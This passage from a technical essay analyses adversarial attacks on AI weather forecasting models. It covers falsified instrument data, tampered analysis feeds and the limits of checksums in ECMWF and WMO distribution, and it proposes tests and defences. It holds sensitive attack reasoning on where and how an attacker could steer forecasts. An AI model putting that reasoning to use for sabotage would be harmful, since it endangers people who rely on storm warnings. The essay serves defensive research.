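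AI models also respond differently to the same data. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) ran four models for 60 days and inserted temperatures from ERA5 during the second half, to test whether the models could infer the wind and other variables. Prithvi-WxC and Aurora responded most strongly and GraphCast least. The experiment inserted whole temperature fields, so it doesn't show what a few observations could do, but it suggests that an observation with a high impact in one model may have a lower impact in another.

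*Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) measured the impact of individual observations in an experimental ECMWF model that forecasts directly from observations. Backpropagation gives each observation's influence on the forecast, so no separate gain is needed. In January and February 2023, most pressure reports came from Europe and the United States, but reports from remote places such as the oceans had a larger impact. Very large innovations had less impact than moderately large ones, so exaggerating a false value might be counterproductive in this model too.

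An observation's impact in a learned system can also depend on how the system was trained. In *FuXiWeather2* (2026), filling gaps in the training record with simulated observations made three types of satellite data look disproportionately important, because the simulated data lacked realistic errors. An observation may therefore have a high impact because the model has learned to give it too much weight, even if the weather doesn't depend on what it measures.

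The experiments support different parts of the case for a dangerous attack:

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| McNally and colleagues | Withheld about 90% of observations | Loss can ruin the forecast of one storm |
| Bormann and colleagues | Withheld whole classes of observations | Loss affects the AIFS somewhat more than a physics-based model |
| Hotta and colleagues | Rejected up to 0.34% of observations in the Arctic case | Harmful data can matter locally, and choosing them by sign increases the effect |
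| Imgrund and colleagues | Altered GenCast's input grid | Steering works for an attacker who controls the grid |

None of them steers a forecast by falsifying observations.

### Whether the attacker has an instrument in the right place

The places where observations most affect a forecast change with the weather. When the remains of Hurricane Martin hit Ireland in November 2022, GraphDOP's 24-hour forecast of the pressure there depended mainly on satellite measurements just to the west, where the storm already was. According to Laloyaux and colleagues, the 48- and 72-hour forecasts depended on measurements farther west, around several areas of low pressure. The sensitive region for Sandy's landfall was in a different ocean.

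An attacker with a few fixed instruments would therefore need luck to have one in the right place. Suppose the region that matters for a given storm covers 0.5 per cent of the globe, an area about 1,600 km across. If instruments are placed at random, the chance that at least one is in that region is 0.5 per cent for one instrument, 5 per cent for ten and 39 per cent for 100. The instrument must also be isolated enough to have a large gain.

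This is a good reply to the fear that someone could use a single buoy to hide a particular hurricane. It is weaker against an attacker who doesn't care which storm they hide. With ten instruments, such an attacker could expect a suitable opportunity in about one in 20 weather situations, and could calculate in advance when one was coming.

The reply hardly works against an attacker who controls a whole polar-orbiting satellite. The satellite passes over most places about twice a day, so it will almost always measure the sensitive region, wherever that is. But in both 4D-Var and GraphDOP, observations near the end of the 12-hour window tend to have more impact, so the satellite would be more useful to the attacker if it passed over the region late in the window.

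However, an analysis usually draws on several satellites. ECMWF used seven microwave sounders of the AMSU-A and ATMS types in October 2012, and seven in the 2022–23 experiments. If these and the background forecast were the only sources of information about a layer's temperature, and their errors were equal and independent, falsifying one sounder's data by one typical error would move the analysis by an eighth of the background error, or 12.5 per cent. That is more than the largest perturbation in the GenCast attack, even on the wide reading of its budget. Infrared sounders, balloons and aircraft would reduce the figure, perhaps by a lot.

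Redundancy also changes as satellites age. According to ECMWF's log, NOAA retired the last satellites of an older series in June 2025, including two that carried AMSU-A. If only four comparable sounders were left, one could move the analysis by 20 per cent of the background error instead of 12.5 per cent. New satellites can restore the redundancy, but during a gap the remaining data have more influence on the analysis, whether genuine or false.

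Satellite data can also affect estimates of variables the satellite doesn't measure. When McNally and colleagues removed the data from polar-orbiting satellites, ECMWF's winds fitted balloon measurements substantially worse, although most of the missing data described temperature. An attacker who falsified temperature data could therefore disturb the winds too, but only in patterns the assimilation allows.

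A satellite operator thus has a much better chance than the owner of a few buoys, because the satellite has a small effect almost everywhere, while the buoys have a large effect in only a few places, which may be the wrong ones on the day. To produce a chosen forecast from many small effects, the operator must push in the right direction in most of the places that matter, before the analysis exists. If the directions are mostly wrong or random, the attack is little better than switching the satellite off, which the Sandy experiments suggest usually does little harm to a forecast.

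## Compromised analysis feeds

An attacker who alters the finished analysis bypasses screening and assimilation, and can read the real analysis instead of predicting it. The pixel-space threat model correctly describes an attacker's abilities only in this case.

A finished analysis is a file, so it can be checked against a duplicate, which should match it in every digit. There is no such check for a tampered thermometer, because nobody knows what it should have read.

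### Who depends on the feeds

ECMWF runs the AIFS on its own analysis, but many other organisations receive their analyses from outside. According to ECMWF's *Minutes matter*, the centre sends about 100 terabytes of real-time data a day to more than 1,000 users, including the fields that national weather services use to start their own models. ECMWF's *Simplifying AI for weather forecasting with the European Weather Cloud* describes Anemoi, an open-source toolkit that ECMWF and its member states develop for building and running AI models.

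People without a contract can do much the same with free data. ECMWF (2024) announced that anyone could run Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FuXi, Aurora or FourCastNet on their own computer using its open data, although many of the models' licences rule out commercial use. NOAA publishes an archive of forecasts that three AI models made from its Global Forecast System analyses.

The data often pass through other organisations on the way. ECMWF delivers only about a third of its open data, and commercial clouds, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, deliver the rest. The licence allows redistribution, so further companies copy and convert the files. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, hosts a catalogue from dynamical.org that puts NOAA and ECMWF data into a single format. Open-Meteo offers ECMWF's forecasts through its own interface and a public cloud store (*ECMWF transitions to open data*). Both services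 mainly suit people who want finished forecasts, but they show that several organisations may handle a file before someone uses it.

### One bad copy or a bad original

How much damage an altered analysis does, and how easily anyone could notice, depends on where the change happens.

| Where the analysis is altered | Who receives it | What would reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| At the producing centre, before its own forecasts start | The centre and all its users | Repeating the assimilation, or forecasts from another centre's analysis |
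| At the producing centre, in the files for distribution | All outside users | The centre's internal copy, or its own published forecasts |
| In a public mirror | Users of that mirror | The same file from another source |
| On one user's computers | That user | A fresh download |

If the original analysis is wrong, every copy will match it, so comparing copies won't reveal the error. But an attack on the original also reaches more people who might notice something odd. If an attacker alters only one company's copy, far fewer forecasts are affected, but perhaps nobody outside the company will ever see them.

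If the errors are only in the distributed files, AIFS users have a particularly good check in the AIFS forecasts that ECMWF itself publishes. Someone who runs the same version of the model from the same analysis should get almost the same result for the first few days. A large difference would point to a fault in the user's input or software.

An alteration made outside the producing centre doesn't enter the centre's next background, so it cannot build up from one analysis to the next. To keep forecasts wrong, the attacker has to alter each new file as it arrives. They also have little time to optimise a perturbation for that day's weather, because users consume much of ECMWF's output within minutes of its production. An attacker who could delay the files would have more time, but a late delivery might attract attention.

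### What checksums can and cannot do

A *checksum* is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The British environmental data archive EIDC explains that even a slight change to a file produces a completely different checksum. A checksum therefore detects a change of 0.001 °C at one grid point as easily as a change of 10 °C everywhere. The statistical test in the GenCast paper, by contrast, had to distinguish the perturbation from natural errors.

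Checking a file's checksum works only if the user has a trustworthy checksum to compare with. An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace a checksum stored beside it. Vaisala's *Radiosonde message authentication* notes that the checksums in weather balloon messages detect transmission errors but don't prove who sent the message. The user needs to get the checksum by a separate route, or the producer needs to add a *digital signature*. The producer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Someone who controlled only a mirror couldn't produce a valid signature for an altered analysis.

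ECMWF's *ECPDS*, a poster about the centre's delivery system, lists two kinds of checksum, MD5 and ADLER32. These are useful against accidental damage but are not a modern defence against deliberate changes. The poster does not mention signatures, but it may not list every control. Users of the managed service need a registered account, according to ECMWF's *Manage your dissemination with ECPDS and the PREd*. Accounts limit who can change the delivery settings but don't protect a file after it has reached the user.

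The United Nations' weather agency, WMO, coordinates a wider network called WIS2, through which weather services exchange observations, forecasts and warnings. Several independent caches each hold a full copy of the network's core data. Under WMO's guide, caches should reject data that don't match the checksum in the accompanying message, but accept data that come without one. A cache may then add its own checksum, which would protect the file from later changes but also make any earlier change look legitimate.

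WMO's *WIS2 Notification Message Encoding* (2024) recommends a checksum to detect corruption during download. It also states that "No security considerations have been made for this standard." In WMO's guide, encrypted connections are preferred but not required. Encryption protects a file only in transit, so it would not prevent or reveal changes made before the file was sent.

The documented checks on the feeds, like the quality checks on observations, seem to address accidents more than sabotage. But an operator may have many protections that its public documents don't describe, so the feeds may still be hard to corrupt.

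### Comparing copies and comparing centres

WMO designed the duplicate caches to keep data available when one fails. They could also expose tampering, but only if users compared them, and the guide says users don't need to download the same file from more than one cache. Users could make routine comparisons without downloading everything twice, either by exchanging checksums with each other or by comparing the checksum of a mirror's file with one published by the producer.

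Conversion complicates checksum comparison, because a file in a new format has a new checksum even if the weather data is unchanged. The user has to repeat the conversion on a trusted original and compare the values. Suppose a company rounds temperatures to the nearest 0.01 °C, and an attacker has added random-looking changes with a standard deviation of 0.0025 °C. That is the largest perturbation allowed under the narrow reading of the GenCast budget if the background error is 1 °C. Rounding would remove most of the changes, but about a fifth of the rounded values would still differ from those in a correctly rounded original. On the one-degree grid, that is about 13,000 points at a single height, compared with none if the data had not been altered.

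Comparing against another centre's analysis is a much less sensitive check, because two centres never produce identical analyses. If their temperatures typically differ by 0.7 °C, a perturbation of 0.07 °C (the maximum on the wide reading) raises the typical difference to only 0.703 °C, a change that ordinary day-to-day variation would hide. Running the same model from both analyses is more revealing, because a successful attack turns a small difference in the input into a large one in the output.

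The realistic perturbation budget also depends on which of these comparisons the user makes. If the user verifies the file exactly, any perturbation will be detected, so the published budgets are too generous. If the user checks only that the analysis looks like plausible weather, the published budgets are too strict, because the attacker can probably make changes as large as ordinary analysis errors. For temperature, that could mean about 1 °C instead of 0.07 °C.

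### Why not just alter the forecast?

An attacker who can change the input to a forecast may also be able to change the forecast itself, or the warning that people act on. This is a strong objection to treating the analysis feed as the main danger, because changing the output requires no gradients and no knowledge of the model.

The usual reply is that altering the input produces a more convincing forecast than altering the output. If someone raises the wind over London in the output and changes nothing else, the pressure map will not show a storm that could cause it. A 15-day GenCast forecast has 30 steps of 84 layers, so each ensemble member consists of 2,520 maps that should be consistent with each other. When the attacker changes the input instead, the model makes the maps consistent, as it did in the believable false forecast for Cyclone Amphan.

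This reply is weaker than it looks, because an attacker can produce a coherent forecast without tampering with anyone's input. They could run the same public model on their own computer from an altered analysis, then replace the genuine forecast with the complete result, whose 2,520 maps would be as consistent with one another as the genuine ones.

An investigator who reruns the model from the stored analysis will get the genuine forecast if the attacker replaced only the output, which exposes the substitution. If the attacker altered the stored analysis instead, the rerun will reproduce the false forecast, and the investigator may conclude that the model was simply wrong. In that case, products that the service calculates separately from the forecast, such as storm tracks or expected wind power, will also agree with one another.

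An attacker who controls a mirror but not the users' own systems has a second reason to alter the input. A company that runs its own model downloads only the analysis and then produces the forecast itself, so the attacker has no forecast to alter. But users may run different models, and a perturbation computed for GraphCast may work less well on Aurora or a physics-based model.

| Attacker | Probably the better option | Why |
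|---|---|---|
| Controls a public mirror and wants to mislead companies that run their own models | Altering the analysis | The attacker cannot reach the companies' forecasts |
| Has access to one trading company's systems and wants a quick profit | Altering the forecast | It works with any model, and an automated trading system may not check whether the maps fit together |
| Has access to a weather service's systems and wants to hide a storm for several days | Altering the analysis | Forecasters will examine the maps and may run the model again |
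| Controls a channel for public warnings and wants to cause brief alarm | Issuing a false warning | It takes effect at once, without having to convince a forecaster |

Hiding a storm would still be difficult, because other centres' forecasts would show it. A trading company that relies on one automated forecast is an easier target, but altering that forecast directly usually makes more sense than altering the model's input, unless the attacker can reach only the input.

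### The 2014 intrusion at NOAA

*Forecasting Fails* cites the 2014 attack on NOAA and warns that attackers could get in through less secure outside data providers. The official account of the 2014 attack shows a serious security failure but does not show that a forecast was manipulated.

According to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Successful Cyber Attack Highlights Longstanding Deficiencies in NOAA's IT Security Program* (2016), an attacker compromised three systems of NOAA's satellite service in September 2014, then used stolen passwords to access three more. One of the first three was the centre that distributes satellite data to the US National Weather Service, military forecasters and forecasting centres abroad.

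*Forecasting Fails* attributes the disruption of satellite images to the attack, but the inspector general describes a less direct link. On 20 October, after somebody defaced a NOAA website in an unrelated attack, NOAA disconnected the affected systems from the internet to contain the damage, which interrupted satellite data until 22 October. The outage lasted longer because the firewall's rules were poorly documented, and staff had to review more than 3,100 of them before reconnecting. NOAA never recovered the data from those days, and its forecasters could not fully determine how the gap affected their models.

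The report documents stolen passwords, system details and records of NOAA's own investigation, but no altered satellite data or analyses. That doesn't prove there were none, since missing logs and the attacker's encryption prevented NOAA from establishing everything that was taken. PBS's *Chinese hackers breach U.S. weather system* reports that a NOAA spokesman said forecasts at the time were accurate. A security consultant quoted in The Week's *Chinese hackers attack National Weather Service* also thought manipulation was probably not the main aim.

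The compromised centre distributed observations, which forecasting centres would still have had to screen and assimilate, so altering the satellite data would not have been an attack on an analysis feed. The pixel-space threat model would have been wrong for this attacker, despite their access to one of the world's most important weather data systems. But because so many centres received the same data, comparing their analyses might not have exposed a falsification.

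In February 2017, the flow of US National Weather Service data stopped for about three hours, according to the Iowa Environmental Mesonet's *13 Feb NWS Data Outage [Resolved]* (2017). The notice describes a failure of the service's satellite system and does not mention an attack. The suspected tampering at Charles de Gaulle airport in 2026 involved false data from one thermometer, not from an analysis.

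The motive for a more ambitious attack may be growing. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the spread of AI systems that analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting those data a possible military strategy, with consequences for civilian data too. A state using this strategy against weather forecasts would have to either falsify observations, which many centres share and check, or alter an analysis, which a user with a trusted checksum can verify in seconds.

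## Models that forecast directly from observations

A *direct-observation model* is a neural network that forecasts the weather from observations, without a separately produced analysis. This leaves no analysis feed for an attacker to alter, but it also removes conventional assimilation, the step that makes the published attacks hard to carry out through real instruments. Imgrund and colleagues argue that once AI takes over this step, attackers can compute gradients for individual observations and "perform the same attack directly on the problem space", meaning on the measurements themselves.

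### What the models read

Conventional assimilation needs an observation operator for every instrument and explicit error estimates. A direct-observation model learns equivalents of both from past data. An *encoder* turns the observations into an internal grid of numbers, a *processor* steps this grid forward in time, and a *decoder* converts the result into a forecast. The internal numbers are not temperatures or winds, so forecasters cannot directly compare them with another centre's analysis. In *learned assimilation*, the network turns the observations into an ordinary analysis, and a separate model makes the forecast.

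*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single learned model, Aardvark Weather, can replace the entire conventional forecasting chain. Aardvark estimates the starting state from observations alone and forecasts ten days ahead on a 1.5-degree grid. According to *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), it keeps only the most recent observation in each grid cell. A false measurement that arrives last could therefore displace a genuine one.

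AI-DOP ("direct observation prediction") is ECMWF's experimental successor to GraphDOP. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026), a real-time prototype now runs every day on grids of about 100 km and 30 km. It builds a starting state by stepping through the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows. *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models on windows of past observations* (2026) calls such steps "warm-up" cycles, in which the system estimates the full state and processes those estimates further. The state from one window thus acts as a background for the next.

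AI-DOP receives its observations through the same pre-processing system as 4D-Var, but it does not automatically get the background check or the down-weighting of outliers, because those come later in the conventional chain. ECMWF names real-time quality control as one of the remaining challenges.

*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ObsCast, a regional system that forecasts weather near the ground in the United States and Europe up to 18 hours ahead, on a grid of about 5 km. One network learns to estimate the weather between stations, and the maps it produces are used to train a second network. Only the second network runs at forecast time, forecasting directly from the last six hours of observations.

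HealDA is a learned assimilation system that turns 24 hours of observations into an analysis on a one-degree grid. Existing AI models can start from this analysis without retraining. Its quality control removes only impossible values. Microwave readings, for instance, must lie between 0 and 400 K, so a reading of 250 K could be 100 K too high and still pass.

| System | Observations | Earlier information | Treatment of the observations |
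|---|---|---|---|
| Aardvark | Many kinds of raw observation | No background | Keeps the latest observation in each grid cell |
| AI-DOP | Microwave and infrared sounders, satellite winds, radio occultation, stations, ships, buoys, balloons, aircraft | A state built up over 30 hours | Shared pre-processing, with quality control still in development |
| ObsCast | Stations, radar, geostationary images, microwave sounders, balloons | No background | Standard quality control of station reports |
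| HealDA | Microwave sounders, satellite winds, radio occultation, stations, buoys, balloons, aircraft | No background | Range limits |

HealDA is not completely independent of conventional forecasts. Producers of satellite winds use a short forecast to choose between possible wind directions or to estimate a cloud's height, so traces of that forecast enter the data.

### Doing without a background

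If errors are Gaussian and all relationships are linear, a network trained to minimise its average squared error should weight observations as an ideal assimilation of the same data would. Redundant instruments would then protect the forecast as they do in assimilation. But without a background, the only other information about a place is its usual weather and the reports from other instruments.

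Suppose a thermometer and the background both have a typical error of 1 °C, while the temperature at that place and season typically varies by 5 °C. If an attacker raises a lone thermometer's reading by 2 °C, the estimate rises by 1 °C with the background and by 1.92 °C without it, because the thermometer's weight in the estimate increases from 1/2 to 25/26. If there are ten thermometers and the attacker alters one by the same amount, the estimate rises by 0.18 °C with the background and 0.20 °C without it. Removing the background therefore makes little difference where observations are plentiful, but could nearly double the influence of an isolated buoy. Real systems lie between these extremes, because measurements from nearby places and earlier hours also narrow the range of plausible temperatures.

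Learned assimilation systems differ in how much they benefit from a background. Gupta and colleagues tried giving HealDA one, found that it improved the analysis by only about 10 per cent, and left it out. They report that FuXi Weather's developers found a background crucial for stability when observations were sparse.

A short memory has the advantage of limiting how far repeated falsifications can build up. In the earlier example, where each falsification adds 0.1 °C and 90 per cent of any error survives each step, the total approaches 1 °C. Under the same assumptions, the total cannot exceed about 0.41 °C in a system that, like AI-DOP, starts afresh for each forecast and reads only five windows.

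A background check is still possible without a conventional background. Laloyaux and colleagues calculated innovations for GraphDOP by comparing each observation with the model's own 12-hour forecast from the previous window. They also suggest screening observations by their estimated impact on forecast error, but they have not tested this. Estimating that impact usually requires later observations to compare with the forecast, so the estimate might come too late to protect the first forecast.

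### Gradients for individual observations

Imgrund and colleagues are right that the gradients are available, since Laloyaux and colleagues have already computed them to find out how GraphDOP works. For example, they calculated how each reading from a satellite's microwave channel would affect the temperature forecast for 12 hours later at Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean. The most influential readings lay to the west, where the prevailing wind comes from. The calculation needs only one graphics processor (GPU).

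Keeping a separate analysis, as HealDA does, would not prevent this. If g is the gradient of the forecast with respect to the analysis, and D is the matrix of derivatives of the analysis with respect to the observations, then the gradient for the observations is

s = Dᵀg

This is the earlier formula Kᵀg with a network's derivatives in place of the conventional gain. The calculation was already possible for conventional systems, but direct-observation models make it much easier. An attacker would need the network's weights, which Gupta and colleagues have published for HealDA, instead of a forecasting centre's whole assimilation system and its error estimates for that day. The input is also easier to predict, because forecasting centres share many of the observations that a learned system uses, whereas a conventional background exists only inside the centre's computers.

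But an attacker who knows the gradient for every observation may still control only some of them. Suppose n observations influence the forecast equally and have independent errors. An attacker controls a share p of them and changes each by q times its typical error, always in the harmful direction. The attack then affects the forecast pq√n times as much as the ordinary errors in all n observations.

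HealDA uses about 10 million values for each analysis, but many share errors or have no bearing on a given forecast. Suppose they are equivalent to 100,000 independent values and one satellite supplies 5 per cent of them. Changing each of the satellite's values by half its typical error could then have eight times the effect of ordinary observation errors on the forecast. If only 1,000 independent values matter, the effect falls to 0.8 times that of ordinary errors. The danger depends on how many independent values the forecast is sensitive to. Short forecasts for one place may depend on fairly few observations, so coordinating many small changes would achieve less.

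*DAWP* (2025), which proposes a model that forecasts directly from observations, notes that scattered, ungridded data make global forecasting difficult. Developers' solutions to this problem help the attacker. AI-DOP's current version uses gridded observations, ObsCast assigns each station to the nearest grid point, and HealDA averages the encoded readings of each satellite channel within each of 49,152 cells. A Metop satellite with two microwave sounders has 20 channels, so it could supply up to 983,000 of these averages, compared with the 3.6 million values in HealDA's analysis. One satellite could therefore give an attacker many numbers to adjust, but only where it has taken measurements.

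It is unclear whether learned assimilation suppresses harmful patterns as well as conventional assimilation does. HealDA's analyses contain less fine detail than ERA5, but a network could still turn a fine pattern in the satellite readings into a broad change in the estimated weather. HealDA also overfits most at large scales, where it matches the training years much better than the test year. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples, since 20 years contain only about 7,300 days. If overfitting also makes the network's response to false data erratic, the resulting errors might be broad enough to last through the forecast.

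When Gupta and colleagues started FourCastNet 3 from HealDA's analyses instead of ERA5, its forecasts lost less than a day of useful range, and their errors grew at nearly the same rate. HealDA's usual errors therefore do not seem to trigger quirks in the forecast model, but an attacker would look for unusual errors.

### Where the pixels are real

The pixel-space threat model is closest to literally true for a hybrid system already in operation. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko et al., 2026) describes a Google model that reads a conventional analysis together with raw images from geostationary satellites, which each stay above one point on the equator. The images let the model issue a new forecast every hour. At 14 UTC, for example, the latest available analysis is for 06 UTC, but the latest image is from 13 UTC.

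The model takes as input 12 hourly images with 11 channels each, at a resolution of 0.1 degrees, for a total of up to about 850 million values. An attacker controlling a satellite that supplies a quarter of the imagery could alter over 200 million of them, roughly 20 times as many as in the attack on GenCast. The pixels go directly into the network, without an assimilation system first weighing them against a background forecast.

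The attacker would still not control the analysis or the other satellites' images, and the network may have learned to rely on these when they conflict with the altered pixels. Rasp and colleagues found that the frequent updates mainly improve short-range forecasts, particularly of rain. False images would probably also affect the forecast most in the first hours, when radar and other satellites can contradict them. But the model uses the images it predicts as input for the next step, so the false images could continue to affect later steps.

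### Missing data and false data

Learned systems can remain surprisingly accurate when observations are missing. HealDA's test data for 2022 had long gaps in the readings from the MHS and ATMS microwave sounders, possibly because of errors in preparing the archive. During the gaps, the analysis error rose by about 5 to 10 per cent for most variables, although geopotential error varied more. Some of the sharpest peaks in humidity error coincided with the gaps. A conventional system's background could have carried information from earlier observations through these periods.

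Zhao and colleagues withheld randomly chosen weather stations when making forecasts with ObsCast. The errors barely changed when 30 per cent of the stations were withheld and rose modestly at 50 per cent. Even with half the stations withheld, ObsCast outperformed HRRR, a high-resolution US regional model. They conclude that ObsCast does not depend excessively on "any particular subset of surface stations".

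Random withholding is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it leaves some stations in almost every area. If ten stations provide useful information about a place, withholding half the network at random would remove all ten only about once in 1,000 trials. An attacker who gained access to one data provider might control all ten.

Even a test that removed all ten would not show what happens when they report false values. HealDA receives a mask of missing observations, so it can learn to give more weight to other instruments where there are gaps, but the mask does not identify false observations. The training data contain many real gaps but presumably no deliberate, coordinated falsifications, so the network has had little opportunity to learn to discount them.

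Suppose a network averages whatever stations are available, and 100 stations all correctly read 10 °C. If 50 go missing, the average is still 10 °C, so the network passes the withholding test. If an attacker instead raises those 50 readings by 2 °C, the average becomes 11 °C. Using many interchangeable stations makes the network tolerant of gaps, but it does not stop false readings from shifting the average.

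(HealDA's training uses a *Huber loss*, which is easy to confuse with ECMWF's method for down-weighting outlying observations. The loss reduces the effect of large errors in the network's output during training. It does not directly reduce the weight of suspicious inputs.)

A network might still learn on its own to give some observations less weight, as GraphDOP seems to have done for those with the largest innovations. That could limit the effect of crude falsifications but would do little against changes smaller than an instrument's ordinary error.

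### Testing an attack on the observations

No adversarial test of a direct-observation model appears to have been published. *Forecasting Fails* and *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* both alter gridded starting states. Even with that control, the second paper's attack on GraphCast sometimes fails to produce the chosen cyclone track, perhaps because no acceptable change to the two input states can produce it. An attacker who controls only a few instruments could probably produce a narrower range of forecasts, although a model that reads several windows of observations would give them more chances to alter its input.

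HealDA and FourCastNet 3 would make a good first test, because researchers can compute gradients through both networks. They could run the end-to-end search described earlier, with HealDA in place of the conventional assimilation and these settings:

| Part of the test | Suggested choice |
|---|---|
| Altered instruments | In separate runs, the microwave sounders on one satellite, the stations of one national network, and one isolated buoy |
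| Size of each change | At most 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 3 times the instrument's typical error |
| Checks left in place | Range limits, comparison with the previous forecast, and monitoring of average innovations by instrument and region |
| Attacker's knowledge | The weights, and other instruments' observations only up to the time the false data are sent |
| Comparisons | The same instruments missing, random errors of the same size, and the same false data in a conventional assimilation system |

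Using the cities and extreme-weather thresholds from the GenCast experiments would make the results easy to compare. Changes larger than three times the typical error are less interesting, because conventional down-weighting already handles them well. The attack should also be tested on a retrained version of the network, since a weather service might not use the public weights.

If the optimised changes did little more harm than random errors, redundancy would be protecting the forecast. If they did much more harm, comparison with the conventional system would show whether the weakness lay in learned assimilation or in the observing network.

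Learned systems may also be easier to defend. Imgrund and colleagues expect *adversarial training*, which teaches a network to withstand deliberately harmful inputs, to require too much computation for leading forecast models or to make them less accurate. But training HealDA took only about eight days on one machine with eight GPUs. If calculating harmful alterations made each training step take six times as long, the same machine would need about 50 days. A national weather service could manage that, though the network might become less accurate on genuine data.

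Forecasting centres could also look for false data by leaving out each satellite in turn and comparing the forecasts. HealDA produces an analysis in under a second, and FourCastNet 3 can turn it into a ten-day forecast in under a minute, so testing ten satellites would take about ten minutes on one GPU. If a storm disappeared when one satellite was left out, forecasters would know which data to examine. HealDA tolerates missing data, so leaving out a satellite with genuine data should usually change the forecast little. The method would produce some false alarms, since only one satellite may have observed a developing storm. It could also miss an attack in which false data from two satellites support each other.

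In *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) describe ECMWF's plan for two parallel forecast streams, one that starts from an analysis and one that works purely from observations. False data could enter both, but 4D-Var would weigh them only in the first, so a disagreement between the two forecasts could help expose the falsification.
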